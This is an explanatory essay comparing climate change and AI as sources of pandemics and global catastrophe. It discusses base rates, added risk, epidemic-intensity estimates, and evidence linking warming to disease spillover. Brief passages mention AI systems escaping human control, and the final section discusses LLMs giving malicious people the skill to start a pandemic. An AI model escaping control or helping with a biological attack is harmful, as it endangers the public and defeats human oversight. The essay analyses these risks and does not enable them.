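# Whether climate change or AI is the likelier source of future pandemics and global catastrophe

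## The claim and how to state it so that it can be tested

Climate change is the long-term warming of the planet, caused mainly by burning fossil fuels. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that once needed human thought, such as writing software or analysing scientific data. Both could harm people on every continent and make pandemics more likely. A warmer climate can bring people into new contact with disease-carrying animals, and AI could help someone make or release a dangerous virus. Scientists, officials and journalists disagree about which to fear more, often because they are answering different questions.

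The dispute dates back to at least May 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, was calling AI a graver threat than climate change, according to Fortune (2023). It intensified in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that laboratories were building machines that people would be unable to control. That month, the New York Times reporter Chico Harlan asked whether AI had overtaken climate change among the dangers facing humanity. His report, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher on threats to human survival, who thinks AI poses a greater risk of ending humanity than climate change does.

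*AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), a column in The Spectator Australia, argues that climate change is real and costly but will not finish humanity, while AI might. A few weeks later, the climate writers Bhattacharya and Bera argued the reverse in the Indian newspaper Mint, in *Our house is on fire: Why we should fear climate change more than an AI apocalypse*. They called then-current estimates of a 10 to 25% chance of an AI disaster within about a decade unscientific but high enough to take seriously. *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres named three "existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities.

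### Two claims that people run together

Someone who puts climate change first may mean that it is more likely than AI to lead to future pandemics, or that it is more likely to lead to large-scale harm of any kind, including famine, war and the collapse of states. Evidence for one claim only weakly supports the other.

The public argument of 2026 was mostly about the wider claim. The Spectator Australia columnist compares London's mood with that of February 2020, just before COVID-19 took hold, but doesn't discuss whether AI or climate change is likelier to start another pandemic. Harlan mentions a microbe designed by AI as one of several imagined endings. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda for the worst outcomes of warming, lists the spread of infectious disease among the dangers that climate change could worsen, along with international conflict and failures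 of food and water supply. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) makes the pandemic claim for AI directly, but alongside claims about the next terrorist attack, the next financial crisis and perhaps the next world war.

Warming could drive more new outbreaks than AI while AI remains the likelier cause of a global catastrophe, or the reverse could be true. Climate change and AI may also both contribute very little to the next pandemic, a possibility the either-or framing hides. A cyberattack that crosses borders faster than institutions can respond resembles a pandemic but isn't one, so it is relevant only to the wider claim about global catastrophe.

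### The terms

A pandemic is an epidemic of an infectious disease that spreads across many countries and affects a large number of people. Natural pandemics begin with spillover, the passage of a pathogen (a disease-causing agent such as a virus) from an animal species into humans. Human-caused pandemics begin with a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Climate change acts mostly through spillover, and AI mostly through accidents and deliberate releases, but spillover would continue without warming, and laboratories had accidents long before they had AI. The line between natural and human-caused pandemics is also unclear. In 2020, in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord declined to class even pandemics that begin with spillover as a natural risk, because human activity plausibly makes outbreaks more likely to start and a connected world spreads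 them further.

The same interview illustrates a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in the past, used as the starting estimate of its probability. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far lower than 1% per century, and Ord puts the ceiling at roughly one in 2,000. This inference holds only while the conditions behind the record stay the same. Those conditions have changed for the atmosphere and may change for biology too. Ord gives the example of a dangerous tool that reaches a hundred times as many people as ever had it before, which makes the old record a poor guide to what those people will do.

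Base rates therefore give a starting point, and the comparison between climate change and AI needs a further quantity, the added risk:

added risk = probability of the event with the cause present − probability of the event without it

Suppose a certain kind of pandemic has a 2.0% chance of starting in any year without warming and a 2.3% chance with it (these figures are invented). Warming then adds 0.3 percentage points of risk. Attributing the whole 2.3% to climate change would overstate its contribution nearly eightfold, and attributing every possible laboratory-made outbreak to AI would be the same mistake.

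A global catastrophe is an event that kills or gravely harms people on a worldwide scale, but writers set different thresholds for it. Kemp and colleagues reserve "global catastrophic risk" for the loss of 25% of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and use "global decimation risk" for a loss of 10% or more. With more than 8 billion people alive, those thresholds are about 2 billion and 800 million deaths, and COVID-19 killed far fewer people than either. Kemp and colleagues concede that the thresholds are partly arbitrary, but they intend 10% to mark a loss that has historical precedents and 25% to mark one that is unprecedented.

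Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use in 2002. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopts Ord's later definition, which is based on the destruction of humanity's long-term potential and so also includes permanent stagnation or tyranny. Kemp and colleagues find this wording too ambiguous to build a science on, because people would first have to agree on what humanity's potential is.

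Politicians and columnists use "existential" even more loosely. Guterres's third threat, inequality, is very unlikely to kill everyone. Commenting on his list, the political scientist Majid Rafizadeh first reserves the word for risks that could permanently halt humanity's progress, but a few paragraphs later applies it to small island states facing rising seas. Sea-level rise may well end a country's existence, which would be terrible, but that is different from permanently halting humanity's progress.

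Tail risk is the risk of unlikely but very severe outcomes. The standard climate example is how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The best estimate is 3 °C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% probability that the true figure is above 4.5 °C. Damage probably grows faster than temperature, so much of the total danger may come from this less likely, higher warming. The public argument about AI is almost entirely about tail risk.

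The last distinction is between a direct cause and a factor that makes other dangers worse. The World Health Organization's *Global health risks* (2009) gives tuberculosis as an example. A bacterium causes the disease directly, while crowded housing and poor nutrition raise the chance of catching it, and a government can fight the disease by acting on any of these. Ord applies the same idea to existential risk. He uses "risk factor" for a situation that may not itself destroy humanity but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the usual example. Climate change and AI can each be a direct cause or a risk factor. Kemp and colleagues argue that warming could set off conflict and worsen spillover, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even AI well short of human ability could worsen older dangers, for instance by fueling an arms race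 between states.

### Four choices to make before comparing

The outcome being compared could be anything from deaths in an ordinary year, through a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 or the death of a tenth of humanity, to extinction. The choice of outcome affects the ranking more than any other choice. Climate change ranks higher if we count present deaths, because heat and floods already kill people and AI has so far killed few. If the outcome is extinction, AI ranks higher. Although Ord expects climate change to cause a great deal of misery, he told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no effect of it that could plausibly end humanity.

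The intermediate thresholds matter because some disasters meet one but not the next. The climate writer Bill McKibben reports in *A human environmentalism* that Bill Gates thinks it would be hard for AI to kill everyone and guesses at a billion deaths. That would be a catastrophe by the 10% threshold, but not by the 25% one, and it would not be extinction. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm object to the extinction standard for this reason. They cite a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set nuclear war aside as a way for AI to cause extinction. The world has too few usable warheads for that, though enough to kill hundreds of millions of people and perhaps billions. The objection is reasonable, but lowering the threshold from extinction to catastrophe adds some AI scenarios and many more climate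 ones.

The two debates concern different periods. People who warn about AI tend to name 2030 or 2040, whereas Kemp and colleagues define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100. A period ending in 2030 excludes nearly all of the extreme climate risk, since the planet cannot warm that much in four years. It also excludes the extreme AI risk unless the relevant capabilities arrive very soon. A period ending in 2100 gives warming time to build up, but it requires a forecast of AI seventy years ahead, which nobody can make with any confidence.

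Probabilities that cover different periods need converting before they can be compared. If the risk is constant, a 10% chance over a decade is about 1% a year, while a 10% chance over a century is about 0.1% a year. Estimates for AI use both periods. The odds that Bhattacharya and Bera mention cover about ten years, while Ord's one in ten covers a hundred. Over a century, the risks from AI and climate change also do not simply add up, because a catastrophe in 2035 would prevent many of the harms that models project for 2080. Harlan touches on this when he remarks that climate damage matters only if civilisation is still standing.

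To be testable, the claim must specify which catastrophes count as caused by each source. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could do catastrophic harm "either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. An estimate that includes both terrorists using chatbots and systems escaping human control will be higher than one that includes only the second, and published estimates do not always make clear which they include. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* says it is hard to tell whether Ord's figure for "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose goals depart from human ones, also covers deliberate misuse, which his discussion mentions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a further category, structural risks, in which nobody misuses AI and nothing malfunctions, but the technology changes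 the world around it in dangerous ways.

This choice matters most for biological risks. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process* that Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the New York Times he worries far more about a virus escaping and killing millions than about an AI doing so. Part of that risk counts as AI risk if AI helped to make the virus, but if neither AI nor warming contributed, the escape counts toward neither side of the comparison.

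Climate change and AI can also contribute to the same deaths. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI industry's energy demand is on course to reach 3% of world consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels expected to meet most of the increase. Under the definition of added risk, deaths from that extra warming count as both climate deaths and AI deaths, because removing either cause would have prevented them. This is a problem only if someone adds the two totals and treats the sum as the overall risk.

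The definition also needs to specify what the world would be like without the cause. For climate change, this could be a planet at its pre-industrial temperature or one that stops warming today. For AI, it could be a world with no AI or one where progress stops at present systems. Measuring warming from the nineteenth century but AI from this year would bias the result towards climate change. AI may also help with vaccines or disaster warnings as well as with weapons, so it could reduce the overall risk of some outcomes. Anyone comparing the two causes should subtract those benefits or state that they have left them out.

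**Total or preventable risk.** WHO's *The world health report 2002* estimated how much current disease and death was attributable to each major risk and, separately, how much could be avoided over the next couple of decades. The two amounts can differ widely. Harlan notes that the remedies for climate change exist and work, and that expected warming has fallen from about 4 °C in earlier projections to about 2.6 °C on current policies. Some further warming will happen whatever governments do. Nearly all the feared harm from AI lies in the future, so in principle people could still prevent almost all of it, but nobody has yet shown a reliable way to do so. A ranking by preventable risk therefore depends on judgements about policy and engineering as well as danger.

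With the four choices made, the pandemic claim might be that between now and 2050, warming beyond today's level will add more to the probability of a pandemic that kills at least ten million people than AI advances beyond today's systems will. People can still disagree about this claim, but they will be disagreeing about the same thing, and evidence can count against it.

### An example with invented numbers

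This example uses invented figures to compare two imaginary sources of harm over 25 years. Source A has a 20% chance each year of causing an event that kills 1 million people. Source B has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an event that kills 1 billion.

| Outcome over 25 years | Source A | Source B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an event that kills at least 1 million | 99.6% | 2.5% | A |
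| Chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity | 0% | 2.5% | B |
| Average number of deaths | 5 million | 25 million | B |
| Deaths in a typical run of 25 years | 5 million | none | A |

The ranking of the sources changes with the outcome being considered, so someone who says A is the likelier cause of disaster and someone who says B is the greater danger may agree on every number in the table.

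Multiplying the yearly chance by the deaths gives an average of 200,000 deaths a year for A and 1 million for B. B ranks higher only because its yearly chance is put at 0.1%. At 0.02% the two would be equal, and at 0.01% A would rank higher. An observer could not tell from 25 years without an event whether 0.1% or 0.01% was right, because the chance of seeing none is 97.5% at the first figure and 99.75% at the second. The ranking by average deaths therefore depends on a number that people must estimate by argument because too few events can be observed to count.

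The ranking can reverse again when we consider how much of each risk is preventable. If policy could halve the number of A's events but remove only a twentieth of the risk from B, acting on A would save 2.5 million lives on average and acting on B would save 1.25 million, even though B accounts for more expected deaths.

### One side's average against the other side's worst case

The most common mistake in the public argument is to compare a figure for climate change from one row of such a table with a figure for AI from another. The Spectator Australia columnist compares a WHO estimate that climate change will kill an extra quarter of a million people a year with a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of AI ending or wrecking humanity at one in twenty. He concludes that even the most optimistic figure from the AI experts is probably scarier than the worst from the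 climatologists. But the WHO figure is not the climatologists' worst, because it describes an ordinary year and leaves out the extreme outcomes that Kemp and colleagues want scientists to study. The columnist also gives no time frame for the survey's one in twenty, yet treats it as a chance of losing everyone "very soon".

Comparing the two risks within each row gives a less clear result. His own article puts climate change far ahead on ordinary harm, because the only AI deaths it reports are of three civilians in Ukraine, hit by a drone whose onboard chip chose the final target. To compare worst cases, he would need a probability that warming kills billions, and he gives none. On average deaths, his ranking would hold if the survey figure is sound and "wrecking" means killing everyone. A one-in-twenty chance of killing 8 billion people gives an average of 400 million deaths, compared with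 roughly 6 million from climate change at 250,000 a year over 25 years. The mismatch between rows therefore doesn't prove him wrong, but it hides how much his case depends on the one-in-twenty figure.

Writers on the other side make the same mistake in reverse. The environmental policy scholar Leah Stokes compares a present toll with a future possibility when she answers that climate change is killing people now while the AI threat is hypothetical. Hattiangadi and colleagues, who consider it baseless to expect human-level AI soon, call the probability of an AI apocalypse minuscule. They call climate change an existential risk without saying how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe. A minuscule chance of extinction from AI could still be larger than the chance of extinction from warming.

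These mismatches arise from habit. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why flying seems more dangerous than driving. Anyone can correct that impression by looking up the deaths per journey. Comparable records are partial for climate change and don't exist for the worst outcomes of AI.

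## Estimating how much climate change adds to pandemic risk

Written records of epidemics go back centuries, so natural pandemics, unlike most other global catastrophes, have a usable base rate. Estimating how much warming adds to that rate is harder. The usual argument has six steps: a warmer climate moves animals into new areas, species meet for the first time, viruses pass between them, one of those viruses infects people, it spreads from person to person, and health services fail to contain it. Researchers have good evidence that animals are moving and much weaker evidence for most of the later steps.

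### Animals meet and exchange viruses

Many animals follow the temperatures they are used to, so their ranges shift as the planet warms. *Pathogens and planetary change* (Carlson, Brookson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how human activity affects disease, reports that these shifts are already creating new contacts between wild species. Warming has also contributed to the rapid spread of the mosquitoes that carry malaria and dengue. Researchers suspect a similar effect on ticks, but the evidence is less clear.

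The main evidence for the next two steps is a simulation, because nobody can watch every meeting between wild animals. Colin Carlson, who also led the 2025 review, published it with an international team in *Nature* in 2022. They projected where 3,139 mammal species would live in 2070 under different climate and land-use scenarios, and estimated that viruses would jump about 4,000 times between species that had never met before. Kong (2026) still cites that figure in *Rising spillover risk*. Bats would be involved in nearly 90% of first encounters, and most of the transmission would happen in southeast Asia, according to GBIF's *Beyond the tipping point for cross-species viral transmission risk*, a summary from an international database of species records.

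A virus that spreads from one wild animal species to another may then pass from the new host to people. In Georgetown University Medical Center's *New Study Finds Climate Change Could Spark the Next Pandemic* (2022), Carlson cites SARS, a severe respiratory disease that jumped from bats to civets (small cat-like mammals) and then to people. Wildlife markets are dangerous partly because they crowd together animals that would not normally meet. Carlson expects climate change to bring such animals together in the wild almost everywhere.

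However, the 4,000 transmissions are between wild mammals, and most of them may never lead to a human infection. The data behind any such projection are also patchy. Scientists have recorded no viruses in most mammal species outside Europe, North America, East Asia and the northern oceans. Bats make up 22% of mammal species and host 35% of known mammal viruses, but virologists have searched bats especially hard since SARS appeared in 2002, so the extra searching may explain some of that excess.

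Maps of where animals live are a limited guide to where new diseases will emerge. Carlson and colleagues know of no epidemic in South America caused by a virus from bats, even though the continent has an exceptional variety of mammals, including bats. They suggest that the local bats may carry different families of virus, or that people in the region may eat and farm wild animals less often than people in Asia do.

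In the simulation, the mildest warming scenario led to at least as much virus sharing as the most severe one, probably because slower warming lets more species keep pace with their moving habitats. Climate change adds risk by this route compared with no warming at all, although warming beyond the mildest scenario may add no more. Cutting emissions would still prevent a great deal of other harm, but the simulation gives little reason to expect it to prevent these encounters between species.

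### A virus reaches people

Hendra virus provides some of the best field evidence that weather can make an animal virus more likely to reach humans. It lives in Australian flying foxes, which are large fruit bats. Farmland has replaced much of their winter habitat, and in some years El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean, leaves them short of fruit. Hungry bats then feed on farms, and they shed more virus because they are poorly nourished. El Niño is a natural cycle, so this shows that weather affects the risk, but doesn't by itself show an effect of long-term warming. Carlson and colleagues think climate change probably affects how the virus spreads among the bats.

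*Climate sensitivity is widely but unevenly spread across zoonotic diseases* (Trebski, Gourlay and colleagues, 2025) uses 218 studies from 65 countries to examine how common sensitivity to climate is among 53 zoonotic diseases, which are diseases that animals pass to humans. The studies contained 852 statistical relationships between a measure of disease risk and temperature, rainfall or humidity. In these relationships, risk rose with warmer or wetter conditions 1.7 times as often as it fell.

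Most of that difference came from diseases carried by mosquitoes, ticks and other biting animals. For these, 194 relationships were positive and 82 negative. For all other zoonotic diseases, 157 were positive and 120 negative, a gap that could be due to chance. Higher temperatures were associated with higher risk in 56% of measurements for diseases carried by biting animals and 32% for the rest.

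Even these results are probably somewhat too strong. Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, and Trebski and colleagues detected signs of this bias in their data. Half of the studies covered 11 years or less, which is long enough to learn how a disease responds to a hot summer but not how it responds to decades of warming. The data are most limited for the diseases of most concern. Only 16 data points came from bats, and Ebola, mpox and MERS, a coronavirus disease related to SARS, had one study each.

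*Assessing the risk of diseases with epidemic and pandemic potential* (Fanelli, Cescatti and colleagues, 2025) covers nine diseases from WHO's list of those most likely to cause a major emergency, including Ebola, SARS and Zika. It uses a machine-learning model to compare places that had outbreaks between 1975 and 2020 with places that had none on record. The data contained 131 outbreaks, according to Carbon Brief's *Climate change is creating new vulnerabilities for disease pandemics*. Risk was higher in hotter places, in wetter places up to a point, and in places with moderate water shortages, but population density mattered more than any other factor.

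This supports a link between climate and outbreaks, but comparing hot places with cool ones cannot show what happens when a cool place warms, because hot and cool countries differ in many other ways and the model accounts for only some of them. The model also leaves out COVID-19. It pools Zika, which mosquitoes carry, with SARS, which spreads through the air, so the effect of temperature could come entirely from the mosquito-borne diseases.

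Campaigners and scientists often cite a larger number, that climate change can worsen 58% of human infectious diseases. It comes from *Over half of known human pathogenic diseases can be aggravated by climate change* (2022). Mora, McKenzie and colleagues searched the scientific literature for cases in which any of ten climatic hazards had affected a disease. For 218 of 375 diseases, they found at least one case of a hazard making the disease worse, through 1,006 different pathways in all. They also found cases of a hazard reducing the harm for 16% of diseases.

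The 58% includes a disease whether a flood once caused a small local outbreak of it or warming has doubled its cases worldwide. The figure is therefore good evidence that many diseases respond to climate, but it does not measure how much extra disease there is, let alone how much extra pandemic risk. Trebski and colleagues confirm that sensitivity to climate is widespread, but they also find that its direction varies. Only the diseases spread by biting carriers responded to warmth with any consistency.

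### Spread between people

Most animal viruses that infect people, such as Hendra, do not spread from one person to another. Fewer than a dozen coronaviruses have emerged in humans, and only those that cause SARS, MERS and COVID-19 have combined severe disease with the potential to cause a pandemic. Whether a virus can spread among people depends mostly on its biology and on how people live, travel and mix. There is little evidence that warming changes whether airborne viruses can spread among people.

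Warming directly affects the spread of mosquito-borne diseases because the mosquitoes that carry them between people are cold-blooded. In warmer weather they bite more often and breed faster, and the virus inside them takes less time to become infectious. Above a certain temperature they die sooner, so risk rises to a peak and then falls. The change can be abrupt. Trebski and colleagues cite work on West Nile virus in which nearly all the response to temperature occurred between 21 and 22.7 °C. Further warming therefore increases risk most in places just below such a threshold, and may reduce disease in places already above the peak.

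*Impact of climate change on the global circulation of chikungunya virus* collects studies projecting that the risk from chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and joint pain, will grow in the tropics and spread to higher latitudes and altitudes. The studies predict that new transmission risks will emerge in European countries such as Germany and Italy, and that Canada's climate will suit local transmission by 2040.

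None of the major pandemics of the past century or so came from a mosquito-borne disease. Carlson and colleagues count ten pandemics since the start of the twentieth century, including two that were already under way in 1900:

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Main route of spread |
|---|---|---|
| Plague, 1855–1960 | 12–15 million | Fleas |
| Cholera, 1899–1923 | 1.5 million | Contaminated water |
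| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 50 million | Air |
| Influenza, 1957–1958 | 1.1 million | Air |
| Cholera, since 1961 | 95,000 a year | Contaminated water |
| Influenza, 1968–1969 | 1–4 million | Air |
| Influenza, 1977–1979 | 700,000 | Air |
| HIV, since 1981 | 42 million | Sexual contact |
| Influenza, 2009–2010 | 123,000–230,000 | Air |
| COVID-19, since 2020 | 18 million | Air |

Climate could in principle affect plague and cholera, but better sanitation and pest control have nearly removed them as pandemic threats. Today's threats are mainly viruses, and influenza and coronaviruses are the leading candidates to cause the next pandemic.

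There is very little evidence that climate change contributed to either the recent bird flu outbreak or COVID-19. A form of bird flu has killed huge numbers of wild birds and mammals since 2020, and some scientists have suggested that climate change played a part. Carlson and colleagues find no evidence for this so far. They think the loss of wetlands might be crowding migratory birds together, which would help the virus spread, but this has more to do with land use than with temperature. They call proposed links between climate change and the origin of COVID-19 speculative.

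How much climate change adds to pandemic risk depends on the definition of a pandemic. If the definition sets no minimum number of deaths, a wave of dengue or chikungunya across newly warm regions could qualify, and the case that climate change adds to the risk is fairly strong. If a pandemic has to kill at least ten million people, the relevant viruses are mostly those that spread through the air, and the case is much weaker.

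The last step, failed containment, depends on surveillance, hospitals, vaccines and trust in government. Carlson and colleagues judge that such social, economic and political factors determine how much damage an infection does at least as much as ecology does. Fanelli and colleagues reach a similar view by combining each country's outbreak risk with its ability to respond. They find that most countries are exposed but able to cope, and that only Papua New Guinea falls into the critical category. Warming could still weaken containment indirectly, for instance if disasters damage hospitals or force people into crowded camps.

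### Land use, farming, wildlife trade and travel

Climate change is one of several human pressures that make spillover more likely. Researchers often name land use as the main one. People have altered about a third of the world's land since the 1960s, and clearing a forest stresses its animals and drives them towards farms and towns. *Land use change and infectious disease emergence* (Rulli, D'Odorico and colleagues, 2025) also links many new outbreaks to habitat destruction and the resulting contact with wildlife. As with climate, the evidence is uneven. Human cases of yellow fever, which mosquitoes carry, rise more consistently after land clearance than cases of Ebola do.

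Farming is more clearly connected to past pandemics. Livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, compared with only 20 million for wild land mammals, so viruses have far more opportunity to circulate and adapt in farm animals than in wild ones. In nearly half of modern pandemics, a new influenza virus infected poultry or other livestock before it infected people.

Scientists have traced fewer than 10% of emerging viruses to hunting, farming or trading wild animals, but that share includes some of the most dangerous. According to Carlson and colleagues, the strongest available evidence suggests that the viruses behind both SARS and COVID-19 reached people through the wildlife trade. Travel matters mainly after a virus has reached humans, because it can spread a local outbreak across the world within days, but it can also bring people into contact with infected animals. Kong discusses a 2026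 outbreak of Andes hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection, on a cruise ship, and argues that tourism in remote regions is creating new contacts with wildlife.

Published rankings of these causes differ. Georgetown University Medical Center, describing the 2022 simulation, predicted that climate change would become the biggest underlying risk factor for new diseases, ahead of deforestation, the wildlife trade and industrial farming. *Pathogens and planetary change*, which has the same lead author as the simulation, is more cautious. It treats climate change as an often underestimated danger, but names mosquito-borne disease as its best-understood effect and stresses that each cause's importance varies by disease. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* ranks land use first, climate change second, the wildlife trade third and travel last.

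That last ordering rests on five earlier works, including the count by Mora and colleagues and a study which found that traded mammals share 50% more pathogens with humans than other mammals do. A count of diseases and a difference between groups of animals have no common unit, so the ordering is not a measurement. Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar (2026), in *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19*, make a simpler division that the evidence supports better. They connect the destruction of habitats with new diseases passing from animals to humans, and global heating with the spread of the insects that carry malaria and dengue.

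### How often extreme epidemics happen

The most ambitious attempt at a base rate is Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They assembled a record of epidemics since 1600 and measured the intensity of each one:

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years)

As of mid-2021, COVID-19 was killing about 2.5 million people a year by official counts, or 0.33 per thousand people worldwide. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 per thousand a year, about 17 times the rate.

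The yearly risk then depends on how severe epidemics are and how many begin. For severity, Marani and colleagues used the 182 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 with a known death toll and duration. They left out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics end. Among severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding a given intensity is proportional to that intensity raised to the power −0.71, so epidemics at least ten times as intense are only about five times as rare.

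For the number of epidemics, they used the count in each year. Suppose that *n* epidemics begin in a year and each has a probability *P* of staying below some intensity. The chance that all of them stay below it is *P* multiplied by itself *n* times, so the risk that at least one exceeds it is:

yearly risk = 1 − *Pⁿ*

Marani and colleagues averaged this over 20-year periods and used 2000 to 2019 for the present risk. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) later reduced the estimated frequency of extreme epidemics by more than half. The last column below shows what would happen if three times as many epidemics began each year.

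| Event at least as intense as | Original estimate | Corrected estimate | If new epidemics tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Once in 59 years | Once in 129 years | Once in 43 years |
| COVID-19 without control measures | Once in 209 years | Once in 523 years | Once in 174 years |
| The 1918 influenza | Once in 400 years | Once in about 880 years | Once in 292 years |

Marani and colleagues originally estimated a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. Many people know the work for that figure, and the paper's abstract still gives it, but the corrected estimate is 17%. Both figures are for a pandemic eight times as deadly as COVID-19, which is how deadly the researchers assumed COVID-19 would have been without lockdowns and other controls. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 actually was, the corrected rate implies a lifetime chance of about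 54%.

Press coverage confused the two events. Before the correction, Joi (2022) wrote in *New study suggests risk of extreme pandemics like COVID-19 could increase threefold*, an article for the vaccine organisation Gavi, that a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 meant a 38% chance over a lifetime. A 2% yearly chance gives an 87% chance over a century. The 2% came from the first row of the table and the 38% from the second.

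Joi also wrote that the rise in outbreaks between 1940 and 2000 seemed to be largely a result of climate change. Marani and colleagues describe environmental change in general, which includes deforestation and farming, as one of the major drivers of the rise, and do not single out climate change. Their model does not include temperature or any other measure of climate.

The threefold increase follows almost directly from an assumption, so it is not really a forecast either. Marani and colleagues assumed that new epidemics would become three times as frequent, because that would be consistent with recent trends, and calculated the effect. When the yearly risk is small, tripling the number of epidemics roughly triples the risk. We can use the model to estimate the risk of extreme epidemics from a trend in outbreaks, but not to determine whether the trend will continue or what causes it.

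By the corrected estimates, an event like the 1918 influenza had a recurrence time of 181 years in 1918 and has one of about 880 years now. The yearly risk therefore fell by nearly four-fifths while the planet warmed by about a degree. Warming may have kept the risk from falling further, but other changes clearly had a larger effect.

Studies of spillover over recent decades suggest the opposite. Carlson and colleagues cite an estimate that serious spillover events are increasing by about 5% a year and deaths from them by 9%. If that continued for about 25 years, there would be roughly four times as many events and 12 times as many deaths. They warn that better detection may explain part of the trend, because a small outbreak that doctors would have missed in 1965 is now likely to be recorded.

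### Base rate, rise and climate's share

These pieces fit together in a short calculation:

added yearly risk = base rate × expected rise × share of the rise due to climate

The base rate for an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 is about 0.8% a year, using the corrected estimate of once in 129 years. A simpler method is to count the pandemics that began after 1900 and have killed at least ten million people. There have been three (the 1918 influenza, HIV and COVID-19), which gives about 2.4% a year. The two methods measure slightly different things, and three events are too few to settle which is more accurate. Using the higher figure triples the estimate of how much risk climate change adds, even if the evidence about climate is the same.

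The largest rise Marani and colleagues considered was a tripling (200%), which they assumed. A rise of 50% would be just as compatible with the uncertainty about detection, and the total might not rise at all.

**The share due to climate.** No accepted figure for this share exists. The 2022 simulation, the count by Mora and colleagues, and the later reviews do not provide one. The shares in the next table are invented to show how much the results depend on them. The results are in percentage points of added risk per year after the full rise, assuming a base rate of 0.8%.

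| Share of the rise due to climate | If the total rises by 50% | If the total triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The largest result is forty times the smallest. For a pandemic that spreads through the air, the evidence favours the smaller results at the top of the table, because researchers have found no climate effect on influenza pandemics and only speculative links to COVID-19. The simulation of virus sharing is the main reason not to set climate change's share of the risk at zero. A much larger share is plausible for mosquito-borne epidemics, but the base rate would also have to change, since these diseases have not caused a pandemic on that scale.

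Even a perfect study might not be able to assign climate change a single share of pandemic risk, because causes overlap. If Hendra virus reaches people only when bats have lost their winter habitat and are also short of food, each cause can be counted as responsible for the whole infection, and the shares add up to more than 100%. Farming makes the causes harder to separate because it causes much of the world's deforestation and also emits greenhouse gases.

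The formula has two other limits. It covers only future warming, since any effect of past warming is already part of the base rate. It also works only if the total number of epidemics rises. If better surveillance prevented some epidemics while warming caused others, the total might not rise even though warming was adding risk. Correcting for this would mean estimating the effect of warming on its own, which requires the same missing evidence.

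Suppose the yearly risk of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 starts at 0.8% in 2027 and rises steadily to three times that by 2050, with climate change responsible for a fifth of the increase. The chance of at least one such pandemic over the period would be about 32%, compared with 29% if climate change contributed nothing further, so warming would add about three percentage points. It would add about seven points if its share of the increase were half, and about 0.2 points with the smallest combination in the table.

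## Estimating how much AI adds to pandemic risk

No one is known to have started an epidemic with AI's help, so there is no historical record for estimating its added risk, as there is for natural pandemics. Estimates rely instead on expert forecasts, tests of AI systems' biological knowledge, and trials of what people can do with that knowledge.

### Scarce expertise

AI could add to pandemic risk mainly by making human-caused pandemics more likely. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that successful biological attacks are very rare because most people don't want to commit mass murder, and the few who do seldom have the training and resources. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could supply some of the missing training. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who worries that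 there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them would eventually act if killing millions became easy.

AI could add to pandemic risk even if it makes nobody more violent. Suppose 1,000 people would start a pandemic if they could, and two of them have the skill. If AI gave the skill to eight more of them, the number of capable attackers would rise fivefold.

AI could also help people who are already trained. They need less help than novices and are better at noticing when a chatbot is wrong, but there are far fewer of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of researchers, notes a continuing debate about which group matters more. It also gives the sceptics' main argument, that an attacker with the necessary knowledge would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

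AI might also lead to more laboratory accidents by drawing more people into risky research or speeding that research up. Most research on AI and biology concerns deliberate misuse, so there is little evidence on how large this effect might be.

### The 2025 survey

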